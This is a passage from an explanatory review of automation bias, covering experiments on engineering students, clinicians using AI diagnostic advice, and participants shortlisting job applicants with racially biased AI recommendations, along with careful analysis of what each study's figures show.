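### Stopping the simulation to ask what people had seen

The second experiment involved 88 engineering students, all using the aid that carried out repairs itself. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first described the experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, and the 2012 paper reports results from the same students.

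The researchers told students to expect five 30-minute blocks so that the students would not know when the session was about to end, but it ended after one block or four. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had used to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared these answers with the log.

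Eleven of the 88 accepted the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened them all and reported the contradiction correctly, but had accepted the diagnosis anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

Three of the four who could not report what they had seen said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. It had actually been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings related to each other, although he had opened both.

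The three wrong answers about nitrogen resemble the pilots' false memories of fire signs. The researchers asked immediately, which left less time for memory to change, but a student could still have read the flow correctly and then remembered what the diagnosis implied. He could also have misread the flow because the aid's output led him to expect a normal value. In either case, inattention alone would not explain the error.

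Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked. This suggests that students who paid attention usually remembered the readings. But noticing a contradiction gives people a reason to remember it, so these students are not quite comparable to those who accepted the diagnosis. It would be more informative to also stop the simulation and ask the same questions after a correct diagnosis, when nothing unusual has happened.

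### How common each route is

With the log and the questions, researchers could distinguish three routes to a commission error: not looking at the relevant information, looking at it without taking it in, and discounting it. The proportion of errors from each route varied a good deal, even between experiments with nearly the same task.

| Experiment | Students with an aid | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After opening everything needed |
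|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | about 14 | about 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 6 | 5 |

In total, students made about 19 of the 46 errors (41%) after opening all the information needed to check the diagnosis. Skitka had concluded from her written scenarios that people in simulators probably acted before consulting their instruments. The Berlin results support this for somewhat more than half of the errors. In the rest, students had opened the contradictory information and followed the aid anyway, so a system that forces users to open the evidence would not have prevented those errors.

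The overall error rate also varied, from 12.5% to 74%. Some of the difference probably comes from experience. Half of the 88 students had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and among the other half the rate was 20%. All 88 also had to pass a 45-minute skills test to take part. None of these figures is a general rate of commission errors.

Discounting looks rare, with one case among the 11 errors, but the sample is too small to show how rare. The 95% interval for its share runs from less than 1% to about 41%. The classification may also undercount discounting, because a student who opened one reading, saw that it contradicted the diagnosis, dismissed it and stopped looking would be classed as having made an incomplete check.

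The task also gave people little reason to discount the readings, which unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis and which the students had spent hours learning to read. A shadow on an X-ray or a gap in a CV is open to interpretation, and someone unsure of her own interpretation has more reason to defer to the software. The Berlin experiments show that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in, but they don't show how often experts discount evidence that is hard to interpret.

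### Two feedback loops

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey offered an explanation of why people withdraw their attention. They found complacency mainly when manual tasks competed with the automated task for people's attention. Their model treats complacency and most automation bias as effects on attention that depend on the person, the situation and the automation.

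The model also explains how checking changes with experience. Each time the aid is right, the user trusts it a little more and puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, the user learns to check even less. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness". A failure reduces trust and makes the user check more. The researchers expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success.

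Aerossurance's article includes an example of learned carelessness that involves no computer. In May 2015, a team of British track workers narrowly avoided an accident near Doncaster while walking back from a site on a line where trains were running. They had taken the same risk earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be safe after lunch.

The experiment with 88 students provides good evidence that failures make people more careful. Of the 44 students who saw the aid fail at the start, two (5%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine (20%) of the others. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking remained more thorough. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. A recruiter may therefore say that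 she trusts her software again after it fails, but still check it more carefully than before.

The evidence that a run of successes makes people careless is weaker. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20. The model predicts more errors after the longer run, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Students trusted the aid more as the session went on, but they kept opening about the same share of the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues point out that this kind of carelessness normally takes months or years to develop, while the longest sessions here lasted about two hours.

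Becoming less careful after a run of successes can be reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable an aid is might estimate its error rate as (failures + 1) ÷ (uses + 2), a standard formula from probability theory. With the 4% break-even point from the earlier example, he would have reason to stop checking after 24 uses without a failure. If the aid had failed once, he would have reason to keep checking until the 49th use. A sensible person learning about a new aid would therefore show both effects in the model, and one failure would affect his behaviour for a long time.

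Failures have this effect only if people notice them. In the simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students soon learned that something was wrong. A recruiter who rejects the better applicant gets no such signal, because the applicant goes to work elsewhere and the recruiter never sees how well that person would have done. Each unnoticed mistake looks like another success and gives the recruiter more reason not to check.

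### How far the Berlin standard answers Moray

The Berlin researchers answered part of the objection. They defined a complete check before the experiment began and recorded what students did while the aid was still giving correct diagnoses. They could therefore identify exactly which necessary readings a student had not opened.

The experiments did not establish that the readings students skipped were worth opening. Students received a fixed payment of €40 or €70, and the researchers did not assign a value to a wrong repair or to the time a check took. The aid also helped most of the time. In the first experiment, it raised the share of correct diagnoses on ordinary faults from about 91% to nearly 100%. A student who skipped a reading disobeyed an instruction and was therefore complacent by the researchers' standard, but may have made a reasonable trade between speed and accuracy.

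Some of the results look like reasonable trade-offs. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient. Students also checked less when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The reduction for complex faults was greatest among students whose aid carried out the repair itself, and they mostly skipped the control actions, which took the most time.

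A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with a similar task also suggests that delay matters. Its most automated aid waited for a fixed time before acting so that the operator could veto the action, which meant that checking faster would not have fixed the fault sooner. People who used this aid spent more time checking. In the 2012 experiment, where students could start the repair immediately by confirming the diagnosis, those with the most automated aid spent the least time checking. Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and practice make the 2002 result hard to interpret.

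Looking at readings without taking them in is much harder to defend as a sensible use of time. A student who opens every necessary reading has already spent most of the time the check takes. If he doesn't take in what the readings show, *d* falls to nearly zero, and the check is worth almost nothing however serious an error would be. He would do better to read them attentively or skip them and save the time. The exception is someone who opens them because a supervisor or a log will show that he did, since he benefits from opening them even if he catches no errors.

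*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to include costs in the standard. It calculated the best way for people to divide their attention in a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the checking rule the value of a check is proportional to the aid's error rate. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people with consistently reliable automation had monitored in a more costly way than others. Whether an operator counts as complacent or efficient could depend on which costs researchers include.

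Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, proposed that investigators stop using the word "complacency" and ask how people judged the risk. A person who did not perceive the risk was mistaken about *p* or *L*, which better information could correct. A person who perceived it but considered it acceptable judged that the check was not worth the time or effort, and an employer who disagrees may have to make checking easier or allow more time for it. Neither case describes the students who looked at the information without taking it in, because they presumably believed that they had checked.

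### Recording how people check AI

Researchers who study reliance on AI have adopted similar methods. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends recording how often people click on the sources behind a chatbot's answer. It warns that people who rely heavily on AI but seldom verify it may be relying on it too much, even when the usual measures show no problem. Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies to source clicks, because few clicks may be reasonable if the chatbot is reliable and the stakes are low. The Berlin results suggest that frequent clicks can mislead too, since a person can open every source without learning anything from it.

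*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about videos and could ask an AI assistant. The researchers recorded whether participants watched the part of the video that contained the answer. When the assistant was available, participants asked it without watching that part in 42% of cases, and watched that part without asking the assistant in about a quarter.

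When the assistant gave deceptive answers, the share of people who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. People couldn't know in advance which answers were deceptive, so something about the answers must have made them suspicious. The smaller increase for long videos fits the checking rule, because finding the right passage in a long video takes more effort. But the record shows only that people played the passage. Someone who watched it and still gave the assistant's answer could have been inattentive or unconvinced.

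*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* notes that studies of AI advice often change a cue, such as a warning or a cited source, and measure how much people then rely on the AI, but less often establish what happens in between. Some medical imaging researchers now use eye tracking to find out. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a paper on reading chest X-rays with AI, argues that a reader's final decision cannot show whether she went back to the image to check what the AI reported.

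Unlike a click log, an eye tracker can record where a person looks on an X-ray or a page that is already open, but it does not show what the person took in. In a 2007 study that Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator for their flight management system's mode and then acted as if the system were in a different one. Eye tracking alone would therefore not have identified the four Berlin students who opened every reading but could not report what they had seen. The researchers found them by stopping the simulation and asking.

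## 2012 to 2026: Clinicians who follow wrong diagnostic advice

A mammogram is open to interpretation, unlike the readings in the Berlin simulation, and researchers could learn little from a click log about how a radiologist checked the image. Medical researchers have therefore concentrated on whether advice changes a clinician's judgement, and in which direction.

### Counting the answers that advice changes

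The most direct method is to record a clinician's judgement, show her the advice and let her answer again. Researchers call it a negative consultation if wrong advice leads her to change a correct judgement to a wrong one, and a positive consultation if she corrects a wrong judgement after seeing correct advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

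| First answer | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians abandoned 23 correct answers, only 3% of the 736 decisions, but most decisions gave no opportunity for a negative consultation because CORA was right or the physician was already wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of these (35%). Readers therefore need to know which decisions are in the denominator to interpret a rate of negative consultations.

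In the other six of the 23, the physician and CORA had agreed on the correct answer and the physician changed hers anyway. People sometimes change their minds just because someone asks them twice, and researchers using a before-and-after design can mistake this for an effect of the advice. The design also makes clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice, which many would not do at work.

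A separate unaided group avoids both problems. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) compared 50 physicians, some with a language model and others with only conventional resources. The model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. But a group average cannot show which answers the advice changed, because a group that corrects ten errors and makes ten new ones has the same average as a group that ignores the advice.

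Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice by scoring those cases separately. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy well below the unaided level. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

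Some experiments compare correct advice with wrong advice but don't test doctors without advice, so they exaggerate the harm of wrong advice. Suppose doctors are right in 70% of cases alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 25 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 10 points compared with working alone. The other 15 points are the benefit of correct advice.

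### From missed cancers to the difficulty of checking

The first detailed studies of automation bias in mammography, published in 2004 and 2008 by Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues at City University London, found more omission errors than commission errors. They examined software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers using it were more likely to miss that cancer than readers working without it. Wrong marks had a much weaker effect. Software of that period marked many harmless areas, so readers were used to dismissing marks, but nothing prompted them to question an unmarked film.

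In *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators* (2012), Kate Goddard and two colleagues reviewed 74 papers from aviation, medicine and other fields, selected from nearly 14,000. They concluded that decision aids usually improve performance but also introduce new errors. How often people followed wrong advice depended on their experience with the task, trust in the aid and confidence in their own judgement, as well as on workload, task complexity and time pressure. In the medical studies that counted negative consultations, the rate was between 6% and 11%. As with CORA, such rates can understate how often people abandon a correct answer when the aid is wrong.

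In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera suggested that automation bias depends on how hard the output is to verify. The usual explanation had been divided attention, because most experiments had made people do several things at once, but Lyell and Coiera pointed out that the bias also occurs when people have a single task, as in some of the medical studies. A pilot can check a fire warning against a few gauges, but a doctor can check a computer's interpretation of a heart tracing only by interpreting the tracing herself, which is the work the computer was supposed to save. In terms of the checking rule, a harder check takes more effort and is also less likely to reveal the error.

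*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both omission and commission errors among people who prescribed drugs with computer alerts. Interruptions did not affect the bias, which is evidence against divided attention as its main cause. More complex prescribing tasks did not increase the bias either, although one might expect their alerts to be harder to verify.

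*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners. These were real patients, so artificial test conditions cannot explain the errors, but some of the clinicians might have misread the tracings even without the computer's label.

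### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

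| Experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups were less than three points apart after correct suggestions but nearly 26 points apart after wrong ones. A hospital that monitored its radiologists only while the software was working well could therefore conclude that junior readers no longer needed much supervision.

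Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the declines of 37 to 60 points combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, presumably far more often than a hospital would tolerate. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Some may have done so out of caution, since overrating a healthy breast usually leads to more tests, while underrating a cancer can delay treatment.

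The experiment does not show that radiologists followed the advice because it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Part of what medical researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

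### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Researchers tested whether training protects doctors against wrong AI advice when they can choose whether to consult the AI. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered the original recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

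Blinded reviewers gave the physicians with unaltered advice an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for physicians with unaltered advice and 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

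The trial shows that trained physicians do worse with flawed advice from ChatGPT than with sound advice. It had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether they would have done better with no advice. The training may also have prevented some errors, but the trial did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They again inserted errors into three of six recommendations, but this time all 72 physicians received them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

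Like the confidence values in the icing simulator, the ratings varied from case to case and could show people which recommendations to check. They may also have let physicians reject a recommendation without checking it, because a red light is itself a reason to reject it. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for other models to detect than a model's own mistakes, which similar models may share.

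### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Many medical judgements are numerical estimates, which advice can shift without replacing. Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly to decide whether the sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. They usually do this by eye, because counting takes too long, and their estimates vary widely.

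In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate this percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated it again for the same images, this time with an AI's prediction. The predictions, including the wrong ones, came from a working system. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

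The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Among 560 assisted estimates, they found 38 negative consultations (7%) and 29 positive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average without clearly improving the classification that matters for the test.

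The AI may not have caused some of the 38 negative consultations. An expert whose estimate drifted from 23% to 27% over two weeks would count as one if the true value was below 25% and the AI's prediction was above it. To measure how often this happens, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI.

They also looked for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. An expert who had estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would tend to give a final estimate near 30%.

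Moving about halfway is not obviously a bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good way to reduce error, and people who receive advice usually move too little. The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert's first estimate is an imperfect record of what she sees, and the AI's prediction contains further information about the true value, so the prediction would be related to her second estimate even if she ignored it. It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards inaccurate predictions, although less than towards accurate ones.

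For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They relied on the AI more under this limit, but made 19 negative consultations both with the limit and without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

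### False confirmation

A consultation counts as negative only if the clinician was right before the advice. The count therefore excludes false confirmation, in which the AI makes the same mistake as the clinician and its advice reinforces her wrong judgement.

Errors in which AI advice confirms a physician's wrong diagnosis may be common. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them revised it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study. Similarly, in 44 decisions in the experiment with CORA, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, though not necessarily the same, and none of these decisions ended with a correct answer.

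The AI did not necessarily cause these errors, because people seldom correct themselves when nothing contradicts them. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What's the Difference?*, where 81 laypeople chose diagnoses for written cases. They changed their choice in 45.7% of trials when an AI voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. A clinician who would have kept her wrong answer anyway has not made a commission error, since the advice did not change her decision. The AI's agreement does harm if it stops her from taking a second look or asking a colleague.

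Rosbach and colleagues tested for false confirmation in the same pathology data, using only cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong. When the AI's prediction was close to the first estimate and wrong in the same direction, its weight in the final estimate was 0.60, and the experts' average confidence was 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the prediction was further from the first estimate, its weight was 0.43 and average confidence was 3.24.

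The difference in weights is weak evidence, because it is hard to determine statistically which of two nearly equal numbers a person followed. The confidence result is more believable, and the increase in confidence is often reasonable. Suppose a pathologist and an AI are each right in 80% of yes-or-no judgements. If their errors are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree, and she should feel more confident. If the same features of an image always mislead both of them, agreement adds nothing and they are still right only 80% of the time. Clinicians rarely know which situation they are in.

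The researchers also report that time pressure weakened false confirmation, contrary to their expectation. They measured the share of the original gap between expert and AI that remained in the final estimate, which fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under time pressure. But this share would also fall if the experts relied on the AI more, whether or not it had agreed with them. They did rely on it more, so the result is weak evidence that time pressure reduced false confirmation.

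### What expertise protects against

Experience makes clinicians less likely to give up a correct judgement. After a wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The pathologists relied less on the AI with each higher category of experience.

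The pathologists' measure of reliance covered correct and incorrect predictions alike, so a stubborn expert and one who recognised bad advice could get the same score. An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, distinguishes the two better. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each and asked them to choose how much fluid to give and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every option in advance. Each physician decided one case alone and the others with AI advice, which was often poor.

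Physicians who received a single AI recommendation chose that exact treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so on this measure the specialists did not recognise which recommendations to trust. Yet they chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas they would have done so in 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

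They achieved this partly by choosing a treatment one step away from the recommended one, for example with slightly more fluid. With poor advice, they did so in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians, although the increase could be due to chance. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case. One physician wrote of spending more time on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching. But a physician who simply compromised between her own plan and the AI's would also end up close to the recommendation, and would do well whenever the best treatment was close to it too.

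Expertise seems to help least when wrong advice comes with evidence that looks sound. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who judged none of its citations supportive kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who judged at least one supportive kept it in only 8 of 23. The physicians who gave up a correct answer had opened and rated the passages, so their errors did not come from failing to look. Discounting is the most likely of the three routes, because they gave their own answer less weight than CORA's, although some may have guessed correctly and had little to discount. The experiment did not randomize the citations, so some physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them.

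### Whether the advice still helped

Physicians in the CORA experiment clearly benefited from its advice on average, and they made more errors by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and physicians rejected its answer in 61 of them. They gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 decisions. CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have scored 87.5% instead of 82.6% if they had always accepted its answer.

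The same data give a break-even point like the one for Skitka's students. When CORA was right, accuracy rose by 16.1 points, and when it was wrong, accuracy fell by 18.5 points. If *f* is the share of wrong answers, gain and loss are equal when:

16.1 × (1 − *f*) = 18.5 × *f*

This gives *f* = 16.1 ÷ 34.6, or about 47%, compared with about 20% for the students. The physicians had more to gain because they were wrong more often on their own, and they had already worked out an answer, so they had less to lose. As before, the calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to a much less reliable aid, and that all errors are equally serious. It also counts any improvement that came from thinking again as a benefit of CORA.

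Other evidence points to a smaller or less certain benefit. In the sepsis experiment, physicians scored 56.3% with a single recommendation, which was not significantly better than the 47.1% they scored alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises recent meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. However, the effects varied widely, and journals may have been more likely to publish favourable results.

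The benefit also depends on which cases doctors use the advice for. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better overall than the treatments the clinicians had chosen. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, and for those whose possible treatments varied most. Doctors most want a second opinion on these complex patients, because straightforward cases already have established guidelines.

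## 2019 to 2026: People who accept biased rankings of other people

A doctor usually gets advice about one patient at a time, while a recruiter often gets a ranked list of many people. The order can affect which entries the recruiter reads, and she may skip those near the bottom.

Search engines provided early evidence that people trust the order of a list. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported an eye-tracking experiment with college students. When using Google, the students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when the summaries of those links were less relevant to the search. When the researchers made the results worse, the students examined them more closely but still did less well. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a later eye-tracking study, found that this trust had weakened but not disappeared. Relying on Google's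 order is usually sensible, and a bad choice of link wastes only a few seconds. Relying on a ranking of job applicants can do more harm, because a bad choice can deprive someone of a job.

### Choosing three applicants out of five

In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what this review achieves when the AI favours applicants of one race.

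Of the 575 adults recruited in the United States, 528 provided usable data. In each of four rounds, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, and then chose three people to interview. The study's 16 jobs were split evenly between well-paid, high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and low-paid, low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher.

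Four of the five applicants were equally qualified men. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Participants could infer race or ethnicity from the applicants' names and from memberships such as an Asian student association. The fifth applicant's CV described experience relevant to a different job. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories, and the researchers kept those that 40 other people had rated as most similar in quality.

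The first round had no AI recommendations. The other three had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one applicant from each group, while the severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The researchers either based the moderate bias on the racial preferences of three real language models or reversed those preferences. A shortlist of three qualified applicants always contained two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

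| AI recommendations | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White applicants | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour non-White applicants | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Always favour White applicants | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Always favour non-White applicants | 9.3% | 13.8% |

These percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Without AI or with neutral AI, participants did not significantly favour either group. With biased AI, they mostly chose the group it favoured. Wilson and Caliskan's summary of the experiment for the Brookings Institution, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), notes that the direction of the bias made almost no difference. For high-status jobs, participants followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, whether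 it matched racial stereotypes or contradicted them.

Shared prejudice cannot explain this result, because the same kind of participant chose evenly without advice and followed advice in both directions.

The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat $8.65, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The round without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with later rounds. The neutral recommendations help rule this out, because they appeared among the later rounds and participants' choices were nearly even when they saw them.

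### What the 90% measures

The 90% figure is the share of shortlists on which the favoured group had the majority, not its share of the places. In total, 100 such shortlists have 300 places. The favoured group gets two places on each of 90 shortlists and one on each of the other 10, or 190 in total. Since 200 applicants from each group competed for those places, a favoured applicant had a 95% chance of an interview, and an equally qualified applicant from the other group had a 55% chance. Without AI, both would have had about a 75% chance.

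Nor does the figure mean that participants deferred to the AI 90% of the time, since someone who ignores it will still agree with it sometimes by coincidence. Let *f* be the rate at which people defer, and *b* the share of the AI's recommendations that favour a particular group. If people who don't defer choose each group equally often, then:

favoured share = *f* × *b* + (1 − *f*) × 0.5

The severely biased AI always favoured the same group, so *b* is 1. A favoured share of 90% then implies that *f* is 0.8, meaning that participants deferred in 80% of cases and matched the AI by chance in half of the remaining 20%. For low-status jobs, the same calculation gives about 0.7.

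With moderate bias, *b* was about 0.74 for high-status jobs. If participants had again deferred 80% of the time, the favoured group would have been the majority on 69% of shortlists. The estimate was 75%, slightly more than the roughly 74% that complete deference would produce, so chance must account for part of it. Kyra Wilson told the university that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious. Participants may well have resisted severe bias more, but the estimates are too imprecise to show it.

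The formula also cannot show whether four fifths of participants would always follow the AI or all of them would follow it four times out of five, because each participant had only one round with severe bias.

### Opinions of the advice and the association test

After the task, about half the participants rated the recommendations as good, and about half rated them as moderately important to their decisions. Participants who considered the advice poor still followed it in some conditions. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, they were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they were without AI.

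Among participants who said the recommendations were not important, severely biased advice that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by 4 points on average, while advice that contradicted stereotypes changed them by 49.3 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar forms of discrimination more easily than unfamiliar ones. However, the analysis was exploratory and used small groups, and each participant gave a single opinion covering all three rounds with AI. The results are better evidence that people can be badly wrong when they report how much advice influenced them.

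The researchers also gave everyone an implicit association test, which measured their associations between race and social status by how quickly they sorted words and pictures when the categories were paired in different ways. Half the participants took the test before choosing applicants and half took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13 percentage points more often.

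The University of Washington overstated the finding when it reported that bias dropped 13% among people who began with the test. The difference is an average over all four rounds, including the one without AI, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. Taking the test may have reminded participants of racial stereotypes and made them choose against those stereotypes, whatever the AI recommended. If an AI already favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs, that tendency would increase the effect of the AI's bias.

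### Whether the participants made commission errors

A commission error requires available information that contradicts the output, as applicant B's CV did in the hospital example. Wilson and colleagues made the applicants equally qualified, so no CV contradicted the AI. Any three of the four qualified men made an acceptable shortlist, including the three that someone following the biased AI would choose.

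Evidence of bias comes from the pattern across many decisions. Suppose each place goes to one of two equally qualified applicants from different groups, and a fair chooser is equally likely to pick either. She will give a particular group at least 4 of 5 places 19% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of bias. She will give it at least 12 of 16 places only 4% of the time. Although the proportion is lower, 75% instead of 80%, chance is a much less plausible explanation because there are more decisions.

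No participant could have found such a pattern, because each saw the severely biased AI only once, and a fair system that recommended two of the four qualified applicants at random would choose both from the same group one time in three. So the participants did not make commission errors in the strict sense. They may still have shown automation bias if they used the recommendations instead of reading the CVs. But someone who read every CV, judged the applicants equally good and used the AI's recommendation to break the tie did nothing unreasonable in that one case.

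This also weakens Wilson and Caliskan's argument that the AI threatened people's ability to decide for themselves. The AI clearly influenced them, and they may not have realised how much. But someone with no preference between two equally good applicants does not act against her own judgement when she accepts a suggestion.

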